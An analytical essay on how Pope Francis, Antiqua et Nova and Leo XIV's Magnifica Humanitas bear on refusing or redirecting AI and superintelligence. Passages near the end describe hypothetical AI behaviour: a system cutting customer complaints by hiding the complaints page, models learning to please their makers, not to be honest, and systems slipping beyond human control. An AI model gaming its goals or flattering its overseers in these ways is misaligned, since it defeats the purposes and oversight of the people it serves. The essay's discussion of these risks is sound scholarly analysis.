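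In paragraph 193, Francis asks some parts of the world to accept decreased growth so that other places have the resources for healthy growth. He is addressing societies that already have plenty, in large part out of fairness to people who cannot yet live with dignity while others constantly consume and destroy. One of his examples of harmful consumption, in paragraph 55, is the increasing use and power of air-conditioning, though he does not mention that it protects people in heatwaves.

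Laudato Si' asks people to consume less without asking them to invent less. In paragraph 191 Francis says he does not want to stifle human creativity but to direct its energy "along new channels", and in the next paragraph he complains that people invest too much technology in consumption and too little in urgent problems. He would approve if a rich country cut its energy use and spent more on battery research. But he also speaks of "retracing our steps before it is too late", and in paragraph 194 he rejects halfway measures. He plainly believes that a society can turn back from a course of development, and sometimes should. He does not think it always should, since in paragraph 60 he calls a ban on all human intervention in nature an extreme to avoid.

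### Experiments on living human embryos

Chapter three's severest verdict, in its last paragraph (136), is on experiments with living human embryos. Francis says some ecological movements rightly demand limits on scientific research, but he complains that they fail to apply the same principles to human life. He sees a tendency to justify "transgressing all boundaries" when researchers experiment on embryos, and he objects that a human being has inalienable worth at every stage of development.

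In this paragraph, Francis condemns an attitude and takes for granted a rule that Catholics already had, but he does not quite state an absolute ban. The rule is in the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's 1987 instruction *Respect for Human Life*, better known as *Donum Vitae*. The Congregation ruled that no objective, even a noble one such as benefiting science or other people, can justify experimenting on living human embryos. Parental consent does not make it acceptable, because parents have no right to dispose of the embryo's life or physical integrity.

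The Congregation did allow experimental treatment of an embryo for its own benefit, as a last attempt to save its life when no reliable therapy exists. This permission makes the rule clearer, because the doctor is treating the embryo as a patient, while the Congregation forbids using it as material for other people's purposes. No success rate could make such use acceptable, just as none would justify a fatal experiment on an adult who had not consented.

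The ban also does not extend to the goal of the research. *Dignitas Personae* (2008), a later instruction on bioethics from the same department, the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, calls it gravely illicit to take stem cells from a living embryo, whatever cures might follow, because doing so kills the embryo. It encourages research with adult stem cells, which might lead to the same cures. Even the strictest verdict therefore forbids an act rather than a field of medicine or a piece of equipment.

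This argument depends on the embryo's moral status, which many people dispute. Someone who gives an early embryo no more moral standing than other human tissue will see no victim and no reason for the ban. The Congregation, following John Paul II, answers such doubt by saying that the mere probability that a person is involved is enough to forbid killing an embryo. Readers who reject that answer can still accept the reasoning behind the ban, since most of them would also refuse to use an unwilling adult in this way for the sake of a cure.

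### The pattern behind the verdicts

In these cases, Francis absolutely rejects acts that themselves violate a person. He wants technologies phased out where the harm is established and alternatives exist, and he attaches conditions where the effects are mixed. Neither novelty nor power explains these differences. Coal is the oldest of the technologies he wants people to replace or restrict, and a few researchers in a small laboratory can carry out the act he condemns most strongly.

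Two rulings in *Dignitas Personae* fit this pattern badly. One concerns germ-line therapy, in which doctors alter reproductive cells so that a patient's descendants inherit the change. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith judged it illicit "in its current state" because the risks were considerable and not yet fully controllable. On this reasoning alone, the prohibition might lapse if the science improved, but the Congregation added that therapy on embryos involves in vitro fertilisation, to which it has permanent objections. The pattern therefore has to allow for provisional refusals, which depend on what people currently know how to control.

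The other ruling concerns genetic engineering that aims to improve human beings rather than to heal them. The Congregation objected to its likely effects, such as stigma for people who lack the favoured qualities. It also objected to the aim, because it saw the attempt to create a new type of human being as an attempt to take the Creator's place. This second objection applies even if there is no accident and no particular person is injured. It suggests that a technology's purpose can count heavily against it, but it rests on a departmental instruction about human genetics, and a critic who applied it to another technology would have to defend the comparison.

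Anyone who places superintelligence in this pattern has to show the same things about it as about any other new technology.

To justify rejecting a technology absolutely, a critic must show that making or using it requires an act that wrongs someone, and that no benefit could outweigh that wrong. Francis's objection to autonomous weapons has this form, since it applies even when the weapons work as intended.

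Justifying a phase-out requires evidence that ordinary use causes serious harm, that better owners and rules would not prevent it, and that people can meet the same needs another way. Scientists could measure the damage from coal. Critics of a technology that nobody has built have no such record, so they have to argue from forecasts or from the precautionary principle, which Francis accepts in paragraph 186 for threats of serious or irreversible harm.

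Those who would allow a technology under conditions also carry a burden of proof. They must show that its effects vary with its design, ownership and use, that some of those effects are good, and that the people it affects can get honest information and have some influence on the decision. Above all, judging case by case assumes that people will still be able to act on what they learn. A government that sees one GM crop ruin small farmers can refuse to license the next, so a supporter of any new technology would have to show that people could still refuse further uses of it after a bad first case.

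## Artificial intelligence in the teaching of Pope Francis and Antiqua et Nova

Francis first connected the technocratic paradigm with AI in October 2023, in a text about the climate. He returned to AI in a peace message that December and in a speech to heads of government in June 2024. In January 2025 he approved *Antiqua et Nova*, the only one of these four texts that mentions AGI or superintelligence.

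### Human power in Laudate Deum

In paragraphs 20 to 33 of *Laudate Deum*, Francis restates his account of the technocratic paradigm and claims that events since 2015, including developments in AI, have confirmed it. He writes that AI and other recent innovations start from the notion of "a human being with no limits", whose abilities technology can expand forever, and that in this way the paradigm "monstrously feeds upon itself". He does not explain the image, but presumably he means that people who equate power with progress build machines that give them more power, then take that power as proof that they were right.

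This description does not fit everyone who works on AI, since a programmer can write a spam filter without any view of human nature. It is much more accurate for people who hope technology will free humanity from ageing and death, some of whom want superintelligence for that reason.

Francis admits that lithium and silicon will run short, but he worries more about an obsession "to increase human power beyond anything imaginable", which treats the world as a slave to human whims instead of a gift. In paragraph 24 he writes that "Not every increase in power represents progress for humanity." His examples are technologies that people once admired and then used to drop atomic bombs and annihilate ethnic groups. The bombs worked as their designers intended, so his concern extends beyond accidents. In paragraph 28 he writes that technical advances have turned human beings into "highly dangerous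 beings" who can threaten their own survival, and he recalls the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov's joke about an age so advanced that it was the last one.

The denial that every increase in power is progress establishes less than its tone suggests. It means that people who want to build a far more powerful machine can't defend it by pointing to its power, and have to explain what good it would do. But they may be able to explain this, and nothing in these paragraphs shows that they would be wrong.

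Francis also describes how people come to accept harmful projects. A company tells local residents about growth and jobs but does not tell them clearly that it will strip their land. Elsewhere, people take money for allowing nuclear waste near their homes and later fall ill. He blames marketing and false information, which the richest can best afford. His examples all concern pollution, but the complaint would apply to any technology whose promoters control what the public knows.

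In paragraph 37 Francis praises the Ottawa Process, the campaign against the use and production of antipersonnel mines, as proof that civil organisations can achieve things that the United Nations cannot. He could therefore approve of a ban on making a whole class of device. But AI in general, unlike a mine, does not exist to maim people.

### The sense of limit

In *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Francis (2023) prefers to speak of "forms of intelligence" in the plural, because the systems differ greatly and each imitates only certain functions of the human mind. He calls them "fragmentary" and sees an "unbridgeable gap" between them and a person. He argues that a system's effects depend on its design, what its owners and developers want from it, and where they use it. He therefore refuses to presume that AI will benefit humanity,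 and he does not think it enough to trust the designers to behave well.

The message has a section on the "sense of limit", which he thinks people forget in a culture that prizes efficiency. One limit concerns knowledge. Algorithms give statistical approximations, and however much computing power people acquire, "an inaccessible residue" will escape measurement. The other concerns human life. People are mortal, and if they try to overcome every limit through technology they risk "losing control over ourselves" and falling into a "technological dictatorship". Gascoigne places this passage at the end of a line of thought that begins with Guardini, and it does recall Guardini's remark that man has no power over his own power. Francis wants people to accept their limits as creatures because he believes that fulfilment comes to them as a gift. He blames the opposite attitude, a "Promethean presumption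 of self-sufficiency", for inequality and for dangers to democracy. (Prometheus stole fire from the gods.)

Francis is criticizing the wish to overcome every limit. He must accept overcoming some, since he opens the same message by giving thanks that technology has removed illnesses and hardships. Researchers can develop a malaria vaccine and still accept that the people who receive it will one day die of something else. His criticism would apply well to a company that promised a machine to end death, work and scarcity together. But the sense of limit is a virtue, and it doesn't specify which machines to forbid. A developer could reply that he wants superintelligence in order to cure malaria and that he accepts mortality.

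Francis urges all nations to adopt a "binding international treaty" on the development and use of AI. Because the treaty would cover development, it could restrict what companies build, though he does not ask for such restrictions and also wants the treaty to encourage good practice. He says that ethical considerations should enter "from the very beginning of research", and that people should judge new technologies by human dignity "before they are employed". A rule of this kind would require developers to answer ethical questions before a launch, and perhaps before a training run.

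### AI as a tool

At the G7 summit in southern Italy in June 2024, Francis (2024), in *An exciting and fearsome tool*, told the leaders of seven large industrial democracies that AI is "above all else a tool". He had time to read only part of the speech aloud, according to *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7*, a report from the United States bishops' conference (USCCB). The official record contains the full text.

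Francis compares AI to sharpened flint, which people used both to cut hides for clothing and to kill each other, so whether AI does good or harm depends on how people use it. But he also calls AI a tool *sui generis*, of its own kind, because a person controls a knife, whereas an AI system can adapt to its task and, if designed to, make choices independently of the person. He thinks the good use of advanced AI "will not be fully under the control" of its users or its programmers, especially once programs can communicate with each other to improve their performance.

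The second claim weakens the first, because good intentions are not enough to make a tool's effects good if nobody fully controls how it works in practice. An opponent of superintelligence could build on this admission. Francis uses it to argue for more human control, and does not consider what people should do if control proves impossible.

Francis also distinguishes choosing from deciding. A machine chooses among options by fixed criteria or statistical inference. Human beings "not only choose, but in their hearts are capable of deciding", which takes practical wisdom. His example is software that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend, to help a judge decide whether the prisoner may serve the sentence at home. The software sorts prisoners by categories that can include ethnic origin and credit rating. Francis says that people change and can surprise us, and that a machine cannot take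 this into account. He concludes that decisions "must always be left to the human person", and he makes no exception for a program that predicts reoffending better than any judge. The same principle led him to ask for a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, the only kind of AI for which he sought one.

Near the end, Francis returns to the technocratic paradigm. He says AI's basic design carries an inherent risk that people will come to think only about what numbers can express, and that AI might then strengthen the paradigm. He responds that "we must make artificial intelligence a bulwark against its expansion". He calls AI "indispensable" and quotes his own line from *Laudato Si'* about directing creative energy along new channels.

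This is the clearest support for redirection in anything Francis taught about AI. Those who would refuse superintelligence can fairly reply that he was speaking about the tools of 2024, and that a person can use AI to resist the paradigm without wanting AI at every level of power. These points show only that the speech leaves the question open.

### AGI, corporate power and human survival in Antiqua et Nova

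Paragraph 9 of *Antiqua et Nova* mentions superintelligence alongside a claim that AGI could help to lengthen human life enormously. Some people fear that such developments "could one day eclipse the human person", and others welcome the prospect. The main text doesn't take a side. A footnote connects the debate with transhumanists, who want technology to overcome the body's limits, and posthumanists, who expect it to change people until they are no longer truly human. It rejects both positions because they treat the body as an obstacle rather than as part of who a person is. The objection is to a view of human beings that someone who wants superintelligence need not hold.

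*Antiqua et Nova* says that a few powerful firms' control over the main applications of AI raises "significant ethical concerns." No individual can oversee the huge datasets these systems use, so it is unclear who should answer for the results, and a firm could steer public opinion in its own interest. The document also warns that these firms alone may profit, rather than the businesses that use their systems.

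*Antiqua et Nova* defines the technocratic paradigm as the view that technology alone can solve all the world's problems. This is narrower than Francis's concept and describes what he considered one of its symptoms, but the document's examples cover the rest of the concept. It says that human labour may lose its economic value if AI becomes more powerful, and it calls this the logical consequence of the paradigm, a world enslaved to efficiency in which "the cost of humanity must be cut". In healthcare, it rejects using AI to decide who receives treatment when the decision is based mainly on economic criteria. But it also repeats Francis's sentence about making AI a bulwark against the paradigm, so it evidently treats AI as able to work against the paradigm as well as for it.

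Paragraph 45 of *Antiqua et Nova* discusses human control of AI. AI systems pursue goals that humans have given them, sometimes in ways that nobody can reconstruct. As the systems become better at learning independently, people's ability to keep them serving human purposes "may effectively diminish". *Antiqua et Nova* asks how people can ensure that AI works for them and not against them. It calls this a critical question but doesn't answer it.

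*Antiqua et Nova* discusses humanity's survival in its pages on war. It describes machines that can kill with precision as only a small step from machines that can destroy on a large scale, and notes that some researchers see an "existential risk" that AI could act in ways that threaten entire regions or humanity itself. It says this danger "demands serious attention", but the next paragraph calls the risk theoretical and says the "more immediate and pressing concern" is people who misuse AI on purpose.

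The ranking was a prudential judgment about the AI of January 2025, and a Catholic may revise it as the systems change. The dicasteries' failure to connect paragraph 45 with paragraph 101 is more surprising. Together, the two paragraphs, which are in separate chapters, support the argument that a general-purpose system people could no longer control might threaten them even if nobody had built it as a weapon.

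### What the note recommends

Most of the recommendations in *Antiqua et Nova* concern how people use AI. The two dicasteries want people to evaluate the ends, the means and the underlying view of the person in "a given application of AI". They ask for laws that hold companies and other bodies accountable for "the use of AI and all its consequences". They say that nobody should pass AI off as a person, that decisions about a patient's treatment "should never be delegated to AI", and that surveillance is unjustifiable when it exploits people or benefits a few at the expense of the many. They also call on everyone, from families to international organisations, to respond as the effects of AI become clearer.

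None of these recommendations is to refrain from building AGI, superintelligence or any other general-purpose system. Even on autonomous weapons, the dicasteries report that Francis wanted a prohibition on use but only a "reconsideration" of development. They demand a clear stand against technologies that inherently threaten life and dignity, but never say that superintelligence is one.

Two recommendations in *Antiqua et Nova* could nevertheless stop some projects if companies followed them. In paragraph 70, the dicasteries quote Francis against seeking to have technology replace more and more human work, and add that AI "should assist, not replace, human judgment". In paragraph 112, they write that people should use AI "only as a tool to complement human intelligence". A company that raised money for AGI by promising investors that the system will do the work of most employees at a fraction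 of the cost would violate both recommendations. It could comply by selling the same system as an assistant instead, but investors might then no longer want to fund it.

### Idolatry

The note's last objection before its conclusion is religious. In paragraph 104, the two dicasteries observe that some scientists and futurists expect AGI to bring unimaginable advances, and that people who have lost touch with God may turn to AI for meaning. They then define idolatry as "the presumption of substituting God for an artifact of human making". They think AI may be more seductive than the idols mocked in the Psalms, which have mouths but cannot speak, because AI can speak, or at least seems to.

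*Antiqua et Nova* warns in particular against turning to AI as an "Other" greater than humanity, with which to share life and responsibilities. It calls AI "a pale reflection of humanity", made by human minds from material that human beings produced. If humanity worships AI, it therefore indirectly worships itself and becomes "enslaved to its own work". This connects the objection with the last line of *Laudate Deum*, where Francis warned people against claiming God's place, because putting a machine in God's place in effect puts its makers there.

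Antiqua et Nova argues against worshipping AI by quoting the Book of Wisdom, which says that a man is better than the idol he makes because he has life and the idol never has. By this reasoning, it would be wrong to worship even a machine that outperformed every scientist, because it would still have no life.

Idolatry has an obvious weakness as an argument against building AGI, however, because people can usually stop worshipping an object without giving it up. The Israelites' golden calf did not make gold itself sinful. Antiqua et Nova cites biblical verses that forbid making idols as well as serving them, but an idol in this sense is a thing made for worship. The prohibition would cover a laboratory that set out to create a god, but not obviously one that wanted a better tool for designing medicines, even if some customers later worshipped it.

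A critic could answer that the temptation is foreseeable, and that a machine that seemed to know everything would tempt far more people than a chatbot does. That is a reason for caution, but people already ask chatbots for comfort and meaning, so a critic who considers it decisive would have to oppose chatbots as well. The objection about idolatry also depends on belief in God, though an atheist can accept the part about delegation, that people should not hand their responsibilities to a machine because they assume it knows better.

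### Two accounts of intelligence

Artificial intelligence researchers usually understand intelligence functionally, so that a system is intelligent if it does what an intelligent being would do. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who organised the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that named the field, defined the problem this way. Alan Turing had already proposed judging a machine by whether its written answers could pass for a human's. *AGI as Second Being* (2025) argues that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's notion of superintelligence rests on the same assumption, because it treats greater functional capacity as greater intelligence. The paper objects that even an enormous table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent by this standard.

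The two dicasteries object that this account covers only part of what people mean by intelligence. Following Thomas Aquinas, they distinguish reason, which works step by step towards a conclusion, from intellect, which grasps a truth directly. Both belong to a single power, which people exercise with their bodies. Someone who has been seriously ill may learn things about dependence that no medical textbook could teach. People also learn with and through others. Above all, human intelligence is directed towards truth, so people want to know why things are as they are even when the answer is of no use to them.

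If anyone says that machines think, the dicasteries want the word limited to "calculative thinking". They prefer to call AI a product of human intelligence rather than an artificial form of it. Leo XIV returns to the subject of imitation in paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026).

*Antiqua et Nova* gives a moral reason for insisting on the distinction. If people equate intelligence with the ability to perform tasks, they may start to value one another by performance, and those who perform badly will seem to be worth less. The document names the unborn child, the unconscious patient and the old person, whose dignity does not depend on what they can do. It follows that people would be worth no less even if machines surpassed them at every task and, as might well happen, their wages fell.

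Some secular researchers share part of this view. Melanie Mitchell, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), lists the belief that intelligence is all in the brain among the fallacies of AI research, and cites evidence from several disciplines that people's concepts depend on their bodies. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2024) argues that computers could attain human understanding only if people redefined "understanding" in functional terms. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, questions whether computation is enough for consciousness and gives reasons to doubt that AI is or could be conscious. Consciousness and intelligence are different, so his doubts support the dicasteries only on inner life.

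Others reject the argument from the body. In Daily Philosophy's *The Myth of Thinking Machines*, Andreas Matthias replies to another writer that language models can already reason about bodily functions and fears without having a body. He thinks that training on people's descriptions of having a body gives a model "a working understanding" of bodies. His reply counts against the claim that a machine without a body must talk nonsense about pain, but it does not show that the machine has ever been in pain, which also matters to the dicasteries. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) takes a middle position, arguing that we cannot understand human intelligence without the body, but should not define intelligence in general by one kind of body, or by having a body at all.

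The middle position seems right to the extent that the dispute is about the word "intelligence". Machines lack intelligence by definition if we reserve the word for what human beings have, but some machines have a good deal of it if the word covers anything that solves a wide range of problems. Experts still disagree about whether a machine has experiences and whether it grasps what its words mean, and settling the vocabulary doesn't answer those questions. The dicasteries' wording varies on whether AI's limits are permanent. They write that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which leaves room for a later machine that can, but elsewhere they write that human thought by its nature "eludes programming", which leaves no room for such a machine.

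Francis went further at the G7 summit and made a testable claim. He said that so-called generative AI is not really generative, because it searches large amounts of data and rearranges what it finds without developing new analyses or concepts. This describes a search engine better than a language model, which composes text from patterns learned in training and can do so without looking anything up. Seven months later, the dicasteries wrote that AI systems can "suggest novel solutions" that their programmers did not anticipate. An argument against superintelligence should not depend on Francis's claim, because a single original result from a machine would refute that claim.

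### If machines only imitate thought

*Antiqua et Nova* describes human intelligence as embodied, relational and directed towards truth. Someone who accepts the Vatican's account may conclude that a campaign against superintelligence opposes something impossible. A superintelligent machine would need more intelligence than people have, and if no machine can have this kind of intelligence at all, none can have more of it than a person.

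This argument shifts from one meaning of "intelligence" to the other. The word "superintelligence" refers only to performance. Suppose a superintelligent system examines the software that runs a city's water supply and finds a flaw that every engineer has missed. Anyone who has that information can cut off the water, and the harm to residents is the same whether or not the system knew what water was.

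Loss of control and concentrated power do not require a machine with a mind either. If a company tells a system to reduce customer complaints, the system might do so by making the complaints page hard to find. It would then have pursued the goal that people gave it, as the two dicasteries say AI does, and still have done something they did not want. A far more capable system would find more of these shortcuts, including some that its makers could not detect.

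The footnote on AGI in Antiqua et Nova allows for a machine that performs like an intelligent being without being one, so the document cannot use the machine's lack of understanding to show that it would be harmless. A sceptic might reply that high performance depends on understanding, and that machines without it will eventually stop improving. That may be true, but it is a forecast about engineering, and Antiqua et Nova does not rely on it.

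The denial of understanding therefore neither defeats nor establishes the case for refusal, but it does support it. It undermines one reason for wanting superintelligence, the hope that a superior mind would govern more wisely than human beings do. If the machine has no conscience and no practical wisdom, it cannot be a wiser ruler, however good its predictions, and a society that obeyed it would have stopped making its own decisions. The denial also removes a possible objection to refusal, because if a system has no experiences, nobody wrongs it by never building it or by switching it off.

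But the same denial means that a Catholic who is certain that machines have no inner life cannot object to building superintelligence on the ground that it might suffer. People who hear that AI is a pale reflection of humanity, with abilities that cannot compare to the human grasp of reality, may also become complacent and conclude that it could never defeat them.

For opponents of superintelligence, the most useful part of the Vatican's account of intelligence is Francis's rule that people must keep decisions for themselves. Breaking that rule would be wrong even if the machine never made a mistake. But the rule forbids handing decisions to a superintelligence, not building one, since a government could keep the system as an adviser and let ministers decide. To argue for refusal from this rule, opponents would have to show that ministers would end up approving whatever the system recommended.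 That could happen if its advice were too complicated for anyone to check and ignoring it were too damaging.

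## Pope Leo XIV's encyclical Magnifica Humanitas on technology and power

Leo XIV opens *Magnifica Humanitas* by presenting humanity with a choice between constructing a new Tower of Babel and building "the city in which God and humanity dwell together" (paragraph 1). He explains the two images in paragraphs 7 to 10, where he denies that the primary choice is a "yes" or a "no" to technology.

### Babel and Jerusalem

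In the Genesis story of Babel, people afraid of being scattered begin building a city with a tower that will reach the heavens. Leo thinks they wanted stability, power and a name for themselves. He grants that the project was impressive, but he faults the builders for their pride, their claim to self-sufficiency and their uniformity, since they had "a single language, a single technology, a single direction". He takes Babel as a warning about any effort that "sacrifices human dignity for efficiency", which is very close to what Francis meant by the technocratic paradigm.

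The other project is the rebuilding of Jerusalem after the Babylonian exile. Nehemiah, a Jew in the service of the Persian king, hears that the city's walls are in ruins. He prays, asks the king for permission to go, and inspects the damage in silence before proposing anything. Then he calls the families together and gives each a section of the wall to rebuild. Leo stresses that Nehemiah listened to people's concerns and imposed nothing from above. In the chapters Leo cites, poor families also complain that they have mortgaged their fields to buy grain, and Nehemiah makes the lenders give the fields back.

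Leo contrasts the builders of Babel with Nehemiah's by what they build for and who takes part. Both groups built, so he cannot be objecting to building itself. A city council follows Nehemiah's example when it asks drivers and passengers what is wrong with the buses before it buys scheduling software. A company that decides alone what the world needs, and tells the world on launch day, is closer to Babel, even if its product is useful.

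Leo's use of Babel seems to favour redirecting technology over refusing it, because he wants people to build differently rather than stop building. But the story's ending gives some support to refusal. In Genesis the builders abandon the city. They don't continue under humbler leadership or find a modest use for the tower, which had little purpose apart from their ambition. The story therefore leaves open whether superintelligence is more like the bricks, which can go into any building, or more like the tower.

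Leo's complaint about uniformity is also a reason against giving one international project the sole right to build superintelligence, which some people propose as a way to end the race between AI companies. This would remove the rivalry, but it would also give humanity a single technology and a single direction. Most people would have no more say than before unless the project's founders took great care to give them one. A worldwide ban also requires general agreement, but it leaves people free to build other things.

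### Power in private hands

In paragraph 4 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo calls technology "a profoundly human reality", a phrase he takes from Benedict XVI, and says that it has greatly improved people's living conditions. He does not regard it as hostile to humanity in itself, but he is troubled by how deeply the newest technologies affect people's decisions and imagination. He also thinks that nobody can yet fully predict their long-term effects.

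In paragraph 5, Leo quotes Francis's warning about the people who have the knowledge and money to use new technologies. He adds that states used to guide innovation for the most part, but that its main drivers are now private and often transnational, with more resources than many governments. This oversimplifies the history, since private companies built many of the early railways and electricity networks, but it describes frontier AI accurately. It also raises a problem for every side in the dispute over superintelligence, because a government too weak to steer a company may also be too weak to stop it. Supporters of a ban can answer that stopping is simpler, because an inspector would only have to find out whether a very large training run was under way. Redirecting the run would also require judging its aims and likely effects.

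Leo also worries that, while some people compete over new technologies and others study them, most are "watching and waiting" and hoping for the best (paragraph 6). He wants a shared effort to identify the spiritual and cultural roots of the change, because people who only react to the latest emergency do not choose their own direction. He asks where humanity is going and what goal it wants to pursue. A pause could give people time to answer these questions, but they would waste it if they only went on watching.

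In paragraphs 92 to 96, under the chapter three heading "The technocratic paradigm and digital power", Leo restates the technocratic paradigm for AI. Read with paragraph 5, the heading suggests a shift of emphasis from how people judge to who holds power. Francis saw the paradigm mainly as a way of judging, which people could overcome by judging differently. That would not resolve Leo's concern, because the directors of an AI company might stop caring about profit and still control a system on which whole countries depended.

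### Systems that people cultivate

In paragraph 98 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo describes AI as something people have "cultivated" more than built. This fits the way developers make a language model. They choose the data, the size of the network and a measure of success, and then a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the model does better by that measure. Nobody writes the rules that the model ends up following, so the developers have to test it to learn what it can do. Someone who writes payroll software, by contrast, writes its rules directly and can look up the one that produced a wrong payslip.

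Leo adds in paragraph 99 that AI imitates, which agrees with the account of intelligence in *Antiqua et Nova*. His two descriptions are compatible because a system can imitate understanding without having any and still surprise the people who trained it.

In paragraph 104, he applies the claim that technology is not neutral to the design of AI. Suppose a company trains software to sort job applications using its past hiring decisions. If its managers preferred men, the software will probably learn to do the same, even though no engineer programmed that preference. An honest user who installs it years later would then favor men without knowing it. Telling people to use such software well would come too late, so somebody would have to examine how the company made it.

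Paragraphs 98 and 104 are harder to reconcile. If AI carries its designers' priorities, then designers with better priorities should produce better AI, and redirection should work. But if people cultivate AI and cannot specify it, some of what it does will reflect nobody's priorities. Its makers may want it to be honest and find that it has learned to please them instead. Redirection would then require developers to have good aims, put them into the system and check that they are there. The more capable the system, the more a mistake would matter. This is one of the better arguments that a supporter of refusal can draw from the encyclical, although it depends on how well researchers can inspect their models, which may improve.

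### A slower pace

In paragraph 106, Leo asks for a slower pace in AI, as Francis did for technology in general in *Laudato Si'*. If developers can discover what a system can do only by testing it, they know less about each model when they hurry to the next. Schools, courts and families also need time to adapt. A school's new rules for one generation of chatbots may be useless for the next.

But a developer could fully comply with the request to slow down and still build a superintelligence, taking twenty years instead of five. The request does conflict with a race, since a company that slows down alone expects its rivals to overtake it. In practice, somebody would have to arrange for several companies to slow down together. Leo has also spoken to the press about slowing AI, but such remarks have less authority than the encyclical.

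### Who decides what AI is aligned with

In AI research, "alignment" means making a system's behaviour match what people want from it. This involves a technical problem, getting the system to pursue the intended aims reliably, and a political one, deciding whose aims those should be. Researchers can make progress on the technical problem without addressing the political one.

In paragraph 107, Leo raises a political objection to alignment that only a few people decide. If a company teaches a model how to answer questions about abortion, strikes or the borders of a disputed territory, hundreds of millions of people might receive answers that follow its staff's view of what is reasonable, without ever having had a vote. The staff may be thoughtful and well-meaning, but the criticism would still apply, as it would to a Catholic company.

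This objection is unusually strong because it applies even if the technology works as intended. If a superintelligence did exactly what its owners wanted, they would have more power over everyone else than an unreliable machine would give them. The argument from paragraph 107 would therefore still hold if researchers made the technology safe, whereas an argument for refusal based only on safety would not.

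The remedy that follows most directly, though, is to let more people decide. A company could publish the principles it trains into a model, submit them to elected bodies, or let communities adapt the model to their own values. This would redirect the technology rather than refuse it. It fits subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should be made at the most local level able to handle them, which Leo includes among the principles of Social Doctrine in chapter two. To argue for refusal from paragraph 107, a critic would have to show that no process could share control of a superintelligence in this way. That would be plausible if a single system acted everywhere at once, because communities couldn't each have their own version of its decisions.

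Leo's criticism also assumes that somebody can decide what a system values. If the technical problem of making a system follow chosen aims remains unsolved, letting more people choose those aims will not help much. Anyone who relies on paragraph 107 therefore also needs paragraph 98.

### Disarming AI

In paragraph 110, Leo asks people to disarm AI, so that it serves neither a race for dominance nor a monopoly. "Disarm" applies to more than weapons here, since even a model that writes advertisements is armed in this sense if a company or country builds it mainly to dominate others.

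The two parts of the demand can conflict. Adding competitors is the usual cure for a monopoly, but several equally strong companies may race harder than one that feels secure. A race usually ends when one company wins or the rivals merge, and either outcome would create a monopoly. Disarming AI therefore seems to require rivals to stay separate and agree to restrain themselves, as states do in an arms treaty. Leo takes treaties seriously, and in chapter five he discusses weapons and AI, the crisis of multilateralism (cooperation among many states), and the need for diplomacy.

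Leo says that adequate regulation is necessary (paragraph 5) but that regulation alone is insufficient (paragraph 110). He wants people also to ask who holds the power and how they use it. If a law required every company to test its models for dangerous behaviour, all of them could comply and three companies could still own the systems on which everyone else relied. Francis warned in *Laudato Si'* that laws fail when the culture behind them is corrupt, and in paragraph 6 Leo similarly calls on people to look for cultural roots.

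A legal ban on superintelligence would also be a regulation, and some people would try to evade it. But people also evade laws against bribery, and hardly anyone wants to repeal those. A ban could be worth having even if it were insufficient, because it would at least make a secret project more expensive and more shameful. Paragraph 110 is a reason not to treat a ban as the whole solution.

### Intelligence made absolute

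In paragraph 113, Leo warns against making intelligence absolute, which means treating it as the measure of every other good. The technocratic paradigm treats efficiency, control and profit this way. Someone who treats intelligence this way will think that whatever is more intelligent is better, and will hardly need another reason to want superintelligence. Many supporters have other reasons, such as the hope for cures or cheap clean energy, and paragraph 113 is not an argument against those hopes.

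In paragraphs 115 to 117, Leo calls transhumanism and posthumanism, both of which *Antiqua et Nova* had rejected, "underlying narratives". He suggests by this that they can influence people who have never argued for them. An engineer may dislike talk of immortality and still work for a company whose founders chose its goals with immortality in mind. But a critic who uses these paragraphs against a particular project has to show that the narrative shaped it.

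Leo shares the transhumanists' hope that human beings will surpass their present condition, but disagrees with them about how it can happen. A later part of the chapter has the heading "The authentic 'more than human': grace and Christian humanism". In Christian belief, people become more than they are by nature as a gift from God, and cannot engineer this themselves. Readers without religious faith can accept Leo's warning about intelligence but have no reason to accept this alternative. The phrase "never be replaced or surpassed" in paragraph 126 belongs to the same discussion, and readers dispute whether it describes human dignity or sets a limit on machines.

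Chapter three ends with "two cities and two loves", an image from Augustine, the fifth-century bishop whose religious order Leo belongs to. In *The City of God*, Augustine wrote that love of self made one city and love of God the other. He held that the two remain mixed until the end of history. On that view, nobody can label one laboratory Babel and another Jerusalem, because the same researcher may want both to cure a disease and to be famous for it.

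### What Leo rejects, slows, governs and welcomes

The paragraphs discussed so far do not use the words "superintelligence" or "AGI", although *Antiqua et Nova* had used both sixteen months earlier. Readers who want to apply these paragraphs to superintelligence have to work from what Leo says about AI in general.

There he rejects a project that grows out of pride and sacrifices dignity to efficiency, an alignment that a few people decide, and an intelligence that people treat as absolute. These are aims and arrangements, not kinds of machine. Paragraph 198, much later, concerns irreversible decisions, which are also human actions.

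Leo wants people to slow the pace of AI, and to govern both the technology and the companies that own it. In paragraph 5 he uses the verbs "discern, govern and direct" for private technological power. States govern nerve gas by forbidding it, but it would be odd to speak of directing something that nobody was going to have. He welcomes technology as a human achievement, and another heading calls AI "a valuable tool that requires vigilance".

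On balance, this vocabulary favours redirection for AI as a whole. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because a pope can welcome a tool and still think that one version of it should never exist. Francis, for example, praised AI but asked for a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons. He named those weapons, however, so anyone who wants to add superintelligence has to argue that it belongs with them, and should present the conclusion as an inference from Leo's teaching.

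### Christopher Olah at the presentation

At the launch, Leo called AI an "epochal turning point" and warned against uses of technology that foster exclusion and domination, according to the Diocese of Hamilton's *Pope Leo XIV Releases First Encyclical Letter, Magnifica Humanitas* (2026). Much of the press was more interested in one of the guests, Christopher Olah. Fortune (2026) introduced him as a self-declared atheist, a billionaire, and the head of Anthropic's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Developers would need this kind of research to check the models they have cultivated.

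Olah began by admitting that his words might sound strange coming from the co-founder of an AI company. According to Fortune, he also counted geopolitics among the pressures on such companies. The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic’s Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered* summarises his argument as being that frontier AI development cannot be left to the laboratories that do it. According to the article, no leader of a major AI company had said this before on so large a stage.

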